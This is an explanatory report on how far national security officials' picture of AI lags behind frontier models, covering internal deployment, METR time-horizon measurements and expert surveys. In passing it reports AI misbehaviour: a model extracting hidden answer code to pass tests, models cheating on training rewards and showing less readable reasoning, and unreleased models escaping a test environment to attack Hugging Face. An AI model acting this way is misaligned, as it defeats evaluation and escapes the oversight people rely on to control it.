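# The gap between AI policy debate and frontier AI research, and what it means for national security planning

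## What is the gap between AI policy debate and frontier research?

The gap between AI policy debate and frontier research is the difference between what people who make or influence government decisions believe AI can do and what the most capable models can actually do. It matters for national security because governments decide which threats to prepare for and what to buy well in advance, and AI models' abilities can change several times in the meantime. Part of the gap comes from delay, because the company developing a model usually knows about a new capability before anyone else does. The rest comes from error, because people can underestimate or overestimate what AI can do.

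### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write code, operate other software and work through multi-step tasks. A *laboratory*, in this field, is a company that builds such models. Few are at the very top. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, counts twenty models that have held the lead since OpenAI's GPT-4 lost it, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

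*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that laboratories may not always disclose what these models can do. When they don't, the government does not know where the frontier is.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone can download and run it, and its maker cannot take it back. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones. That estimate dates from late 2025 and relies on outside data.

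An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. UK AISI uses question sets that a computer can mark, long written tasks such as a laboratory protocol, simulated computer networks for the model to attack, and attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards. It also measures *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance compared with other tools. In one uplift study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet.

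Few participants in the AI policy debate test models themselves. The debate includes legislators, who pass laws and approve spending, and officials who advise ministers or run agencies. Armed forces and intelligence services also take part, because they use AI and assess what adversaries might do with it. Think tanks write proposals, journalists decide which findings get wide coverage, and AI companies lobby and supply much of the evidence.

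### The three lags

The *access lag* is the time between when a laboratory has a capability and when outsiders can see or test it. Testing before release shortens this lag as far as the company allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for capability tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) drafted.

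METR then got a much closer look at internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes METR's main conclusions public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An earlier Anthropic document had put the company's rate of improvement at 1.7 times its former pace, while METR, which included newer models not yet released, estimated 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The interval around METR's figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference at most suggests that including the unreleased models raised the estimate.

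The *understanding lag* is the time between evidence of a capability becoming available and officials understanding it. Evidence often reaches them through several intermediaries. When METR updated its best-known chart in November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on the update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised that report. The magazine said that people had often misread the original chart. People also hold on to old impressions of AI. GPT-4 is the model most people remember from the first years of AI use, according to One Useful Thing, yet 180 models now outperform the original version of GPT-4, and nineteen of those can run on a phone. An official who still pictures GPT-4 is more than three years behind, however promptly the laboratories publish.

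The *response lag* is the time between officials understanding a capability and their institutions acting on it. Institutions may first have to pass laws or hire staff. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, had lost about a third of its workforce by the time officials wanted it to do more about AI-related threats. It planned to fill some 300 posts, but Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that would be enough.

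To see how the lags add up, suppose a laboratory trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in the control software of water plants.

| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Laboratory staff discover the capability in an unreleased model | |
| 1 June 2027 | The company releases the model, and outside testers find the capability | Access: 4 months |
| 1 September 2027 | Ministry officials read the test results and accept them | Understanding: 3 months |
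| 1 June 2028 | Water plants complete the repairs that the ministry ordered | Response: 9 months |

The total is sixteen months. It would still have been twelve if the company had admitted government testers on the first day and everything else had taken as long as before. Meanwhile, if open-weight models catch up with the released one in four to eight months, anyone can download the same capability between October 2027 and February 2028, at least four months before the plants are ready. Real cases are less orderly, and an agency may start work in response to a warning it only half believes.

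### Time horizons and the growth formula

The faster models improve during a lag, the more the lag matters. The usual measure of improvement is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

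To measure it, METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI model attempt each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, T the time the task takes a person, h the 50% time horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is one half.

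*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows the results rising from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model is often several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to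 the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. METR (2026) added more tasks in a January 2026 revision and again found about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later reports give figures of around four months. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites 3.6 months for the November update.

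| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 290 times |

During the sixteen months of the water-plant case, the length of the tasks that frontier models can do grows nearly fivefold if it doubles every seven months, and sixteenfold if it doubles every four. The repairs deal with the model of February 2027, but attackers may have something considerably better by the time the repairs are complete.

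The 89-day figure deserves the most caution. It covers a short period, METR published no confidence interval for it, and switching to a new set of tasks alone lowered it from 109 days. In March 2026, METR also corrected an error that affected its measurements.

### Where the yardstick fails

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks that the model fails. By 2026 METR was running short of such tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and a warning that measurements above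 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the models' abilities even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

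In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new suite with much longer tasks. Press accounts put the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at about a working week. The new suite extends the scale, but the human times behind it are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. The growth rate seems more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler adds that one possible bias, stronger human testers on the harder tasks, could still change the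 doubling time.

### Errors in both directions

Lag leads officials to underrate AI, but they can also overrate it because models' abilities are very uneven. UK AISI found that models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions but struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. A minister who hears only the first result will overestimate how useful the models were to a would-be weapon maker, while one who hears only the second will underestimate their knowledge of biology. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, warns of both overreliance in some areas and underestimation in others.

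Newer models also do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

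Time horizons can mislead in the same way. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that the chart of May 2026 sets a low bar by counting success half the time, and that it covers only software tasks. The investor Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work to calculate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes. Projections from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Some of that difference comes from the units, because, as Naam acknowledges, an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even after allowing for this, a factor of three or four remains. Anyone who reads a horizon of a week as a week of ordinary office work is therefore overrating the model, perhaps badly. But OpenAI's figures also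 show rapid improvement, with its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubling from 23% to 46% between March and October.

### What national security planning covers

National security planning begins with threat assessment, in which analysts judge who could do harm, by what means and how soon. Strategy sets priorities among those threats. Budgets allocate money to those priorities, often long before anyone spends it, and procurement uses the money to buy equipment, software and services. Contingency plans set out what agencies, armed forces and the operators of essential services will do if a particular event happens.

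Each of these relies on some estimate of what AI can do. An analyst has to judge whether a small criminal group could now carry out a cyberattack that used to need a state's resources, and a procurement officer has to judge whether an AI tool will work reliably enough to buy. The analyst can revise an assessment within weeks of accepting new evidence, but a ministry that has signed a contract for several years may have to keep to it even if the estimate behind it was wrong.

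Contingency plans depend less on an exact estimate of the doubling time. CISA has urged critical infrastructure operators to plan for working offline in case of a cyberattack, and a hospital or water utility that can work offline is better protected whether the doubling time is seven months or three.

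## How far ahead of released models are the ones inside the laboratories?

The best models inside the leading laboratories are probably three to six months ahead of the ones the public can use. The estimate is rough, because companies announce when they release a model but rarely say when they finished it. The lead also varies from model to model, and it may have grown during 2026.

### Why companies keep models inside

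Some of the delay is safety testing. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies while staff test and refine them. Both researchers think this is good.

By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were finding problems they did not know how to fix. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. The models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and they showed less of the written reasoning that researchers use to supervise them. On 18 November, OpenAI said in a statement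 that it now holds models back, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time.

Cost is another reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in drafts leaked in March 2026, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it more efficient before any general release. Cost also seems to have held back Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024. Anthropic trained it but found that it improved on the older version by less than its size and cost warranted, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*.

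Companies also want to keep their work from rivals, who can use distillation to train a model on the answers of a better one. American laboratories accuse Chinese developers of doing this. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg analysis, suggests that limiting access to Mythos may have helped Anthropic guard against distillation.

The remaining reason to keep a model internal gets stronger as models improve. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), points out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff a laboratory has. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions. That could be worth far more than the income from selling access, which would also give competitors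 the same help.

### What outsiders cannot see

Acharya and Delaney argued in August 2025 that policymakers could not see the most capable AI systems. Because every model spends months inside its company, a new ability in hacking or bioweapon design appears first in a model that only staff can use. Companies have more reason to keep models to themselves as the models get better at AI research, so the gap could widen, and the public may never get some important systems. Legislators meanwhile debate the chatbots and deepfakes they can see. Acharya and Delaney wanted the US government to require more disclosure about internal models and to test them earlier in development.

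Stix and colleagues add that an internal model may differ from the public one in more than age. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computing clusters, or help to train its successor. So even on the day of release, staff may have a version that does things the public version refuses. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is inference, since companies publish very little about internal use.

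Outsiders have since seen more of the laboratories' unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies also publicise what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

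An official can therefore know that a powerful unreleased model exists but have no way to try it. After the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. His statement suggests that Congress was still short of first-hand information.

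### The known intervals

| Model | Evidence that it existed | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | In internal use for six months before release | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | Gold-medal-level result, July 2025 | Still months away in late August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Training complete by 27 March 2026 | April 2026, to selected organisations only | Unknown, because the leak gives only a latest date |
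| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Training complete in July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Completion date unknown | 3 September 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Existed by 18 November 2026 at the latest | Held back | Unknown |
| Model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts (OpenAI) | Manuscripts published 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

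Stix and colleagues took the figure for GPT-4 from OpenAI's own statements. They found a longer interval for Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made available in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

"Model 2" is a codename from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also gives completion dates for two later models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In late November, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* still described OpenAI's mathematics model as unreleased.

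Only GPT-4 has a complete interval in the table. The figures for Model 2 and the mathematics model are minimums, and they grow every week the company waits. An average of completed intervals would be too short, because it would leave out the models that companies have held back longest.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The growth formula also converts a lead in months into a difference in ability. A six-month lead multiplies the time horizon by

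2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 at a four-month doubling time, and 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 at seven months.

If the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours, the best internal one's would be about 34 hours in the faster case and 22 hours in the slower one. Someone who tested only public models would conclude that AI can handle tasks of one and a half working days, when the laboratory's staff could already give it tasks of three or four.

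The lead in months can also be estimated from the difference in time horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's exercise in early 2026 put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half for the best public models and three to four hours for the best internal ones. The internal models could therefore handle tasks 2 to 2.7 times as long, which implies a lead of four to six months if the horizon doubles every four months. But the interval for the public figure runs from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, and that uncertainty alone means the lead could be anywhere from under one month to nine.

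In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its own. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the *log-perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

Here N is the number of pieces and p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI then upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, and that model began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

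The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity score improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and that a newer internal model scores better still. This supports the idea of a substantial hidden lead, but the improvement is hard to convert into months because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 can do far more. The score covers only the first phase of training, not the company's later work on the model.

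### AI research by AI

The speed at which AI improves AI is even harder to judge from outside. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says it is difficult for external observers and policymakers to get a strong sense of the rate because the work happens in company code and on company computers (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Most of the figures come from the companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. It also found that its developers were writing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as The Decoder reported. In a March survey of 130 employees,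 the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. By October, users of the newest internal model estimated a factor of twelve in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

Even if the estimate of twelve were right, the company's research would not go twelve times as fast. Suppose AI made half of the research process twelve times faster but did not speed up the other half, which might include waiting for experiments to finish. The whole process would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so research would go about 1.85 times as fast. Speeding up the first half even more would barely help, because the other half would already take up nearly all of the new total.

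The estimate in Anthropic's August risk report was similar. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it was less confident in this than before because its tests were becoming too easy. METR later saw both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

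METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. This is compatible with the August statement because METR's figure includes acceleration from every cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure METR called very uncertain. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone, which is less than two. METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. There is good evidence of a faster pace at one company over one year, but not of a lasting doubling across the industry.

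OpenAI's Pachocki also reports a steep acceleration in the company's progress in 2026, but he attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that independent tests of public models by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best released models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the internal data.

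### Does competition keep the interval short?

Competition plausibly does much to narrow the gap between internal and released models. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals that release theirs, and it has to recover the high cost of training. For three years the leading developers released better models at ever shorter intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI both need revenue, and according to thezvi, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that its chief executive's call to slow AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

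The steady improvement of public models fits this view. If companies had begun keeping their progress private, the public trend should have flattened, but it had not by August 2026.

But the same trend is hard to reconcile with an interval that is both short and constant. If public results always lagged internal ones by six months, an internal acceleration that began in October 2025 should have been publicly visible by April 2026. It may have been too slight to notice at first, since estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have risen as newer models were added to the data. Or Anthropic's index may differ too much from Epoch's for a fair comparison. If neither explanation holds, the interval has been getting longer.

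Competition also pushes companies to train better models, whether or not they release them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who feel unable to slow down safely on their own. If they keep training at full speed while safety problems delay releases, the gap between internal and released models grows. Stix and colleagues foresaw that the gap could also grow if companies near the most valuable capabilities stopped selling their best models to keep rivals from using them.

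Competition probably kept most intervals to around half a year or less until mid-2026. It is a less reliable limit now that OpenAI is openly holding models back and Anthropic has said it may do so "even when it costs us", though neither company has announced that it will stop releasing frontier models.

### The adaptation buffer

The interval can also give society time to prepare for a capability before everyone has it. Acharya and Delaney call this time an "adaptation buffer". For instance, a company might let security firms use an unreleased model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use a similar model to exploit them.

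The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’* reported that leaked drafts described early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a way to give organisations a "head start" on strengthening their code. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic then limited the model to defensive work by selected partners. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* names eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and credits the model with finding thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

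The buffer is the time between defenders getting access to a model and attackers getting access to an equivalent one. It is long enough only if the repairs take less time than that. In the water-plant example, the plants would need a one-year buffer even if government testers had access on the first day, but the company released the model after four months.

A company cannot lengthen the buffer indefinitely by waiting, because its rivals may catch up. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news. The harms did not appear, and by November alternatives were available.

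The company's choice of partners also matters. A partner such as Microsoft can fix software that millions of organisations use, but a water utility outside the programme still has to install the fix, and it may run old equipment that no partner maintains.

The buffer also depends on the model staying inside the laboratory. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before any outside defender could prepare for them.

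## How accurate are officials' and experts' beliefs about what AI can do?

Few officials can try an unreleased model, so most judge AI by public models, company statements and news reports. The closest test of such judgements is the record of numerical forecasters, who have mostly underestimated AI progress. But officials and others have sometimes claimed more about particular models than the evidence supports.

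### What national security practitioners believe

The most detailed evidence on officials comes from a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. IST knew of no earlier public data on what this community thinks about AI.

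| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median best guess 2032; 80% of respondents expected it by 2035 |
| AI significantly beyond humans in all domains | Median best guess 2038; twenty respondents said the transition would never happen |
| Reliable warning signs before human-level AI | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
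| AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more |
| Biggest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulation (48%), coordination between government and companies (38%) |

Few respondents gave answers near the median of 33% for loss of control, as most answers clustered at the two extremes. The wording may partly explain this, because it covers both an agent that escapes from a test for a weekend and one that nobody can ever shut down.

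The most publicized result concerns acceptable risk. IST asked how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was, and how much of that risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. On the second question, 35% of respondents put the limit below 1%, 12% put it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 25 thought the risk was higher than their limit, nine put the two in the same range, and 22 thought the risk was lower. IST's headline figure, 61% "at or above" their own limit, combines the 25 with the nine. In discussing the findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 45% of the 56 thought so.

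Speakers at the launch event overstated the survey's findings further. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it would probably not happen. A biosecurity adviser at the same event said 70% of respondents believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. In fact 33% believed that, and another 37% expected it within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey, so the 33% is about eight people. An official who attended the launch but did not read the survey would have thought respondents were more alarmed than they were.

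Most of the survey is about the future and cannot be scored yet, but a few answers are about what AI can do now. Of the 42 people who took the cybersecurity section, 92% thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought agents could match human experts on specific tasks. The 92% were right, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities that spring.

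Respondents were more critical of their colleagues. Nearly all who commented thought that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Some also saw overestimates. One thought that leaders overrate what AI can do now and soon, and underrate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Many added that the government cannot test models itself and has to rely on what companies tell it. They saw no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control, and almost nobody in the nuclear section thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

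These are mostly specialists' views, since more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. IST found them through professional networks and personal recommendations, and acknowledges that people who consider AI important are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns on AI risk and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST wrote the questions with outside advice, and nothing in the results suggests that the funder shaped them, but people with a strong interest in AI risk may have been more willing to take part. A budget official or commander who has never worked on AI probably knows less about it than these respondents and may worry less about it.

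The survey is even less informative about Congress, because about sixteen respondents had worked there, as members, staff or employees of a support agency. That is far too few to show what legislators believe AI can do, let alone whether those beliefs are accurate.

### How well have forecasters done?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks people for numerical forecasts and later compares them with what happened. Its panels include AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022 it ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. They overestimated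 progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel. In late 2025 it asked for predictions of the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, four or five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

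But the section had only fifteen problems, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. The best models at the time of the forecast had each solved one. The experts in effect predicted that the next year's best model would solve two, which was three too few. Five successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast was also about the best score of any model, which gives a lucky run more weight. The forecast was too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

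Forecasts of METR's time horizon are a better test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents forecast the length of task the best model could do at that success rate by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

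That was already above the public's forecast for the end of December and close to the experts'. If growth then continued at its recent pace, the horizon at the end of the year would be

3.1 × 2^(7.8/4) ≈ 12 hours at a four-month doubling time, and 3.1 × 2^(7.8/7) ≈ 6.7 hours at seven months,

where 3.1 is the May value in hours and 7.8 the number of months left. The experts' forecast would be too low by a factor of two in the slower case and three and a half in the faster one. They also put an even chance on models reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. At the same two growth rates, models would pass eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027.

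Much of this error probably came from the access lag. METR tested the laboratories' internal models in February and March and estimated their 80% horizon at three to four hours. When FRI asked its experts in April what AI would be able to do by the end of December, the laboratories already had models that matched the experts' forecast. Even a careful extrapolation of the public trend would have been too low, because its starting point was out of date.

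Forecasters have become somewhat less conservative about AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

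Experts have also made bold predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. A year later, an Anthropic mathematician used a model to present a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof, even this forecast will have been too cautious about timing. But most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about superintelligence, and nobody yet knows which are more accurate.

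### Why 2032 and 2050 answer different questions

IST's respondents gave a median date of 2032 for human-level AI. FRI's experts gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Most of the eighteen-year difference may come from differences in what the two surveys asked. New events do not explain it, because the surveys overlapped in time.

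| | IST | FRI |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2032 | 2050 |
| Standard | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks |
| Cost and availability | No requirement | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Event | Such AI emerges | More than half of FRI's panel agrees that it exists |
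| Condition | None | The event happens before 2100 |

A model could meet IST's standard years before it met FRI's. Suppose a company had a system in 2032 that reasoned as well as a good professional in every subject but cost twenty times a person's salary to run. IST's respondents could call that human-level AI, but FRI's panel could not until the cost fell. The system also would not meet FRI's standard if the company kept it internal.

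The condition in the last row works in the opposite direction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100, and 2050 was the median date if it did. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between FRI's conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions, but the gap between the two headline dates would be wider without the condition.

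FRI's question is also about what other people will say, which is easy to overlook. FRI itself once reported a question of this type as an ordinary probability. It corrected the text after critics objected, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to describe AI in 2030 as closest to a scenario of "rapid" progress, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. For example, if everyone on the panel thought the chance was 40%, they might all still expect nearly every panellist to choose a slower scenario.

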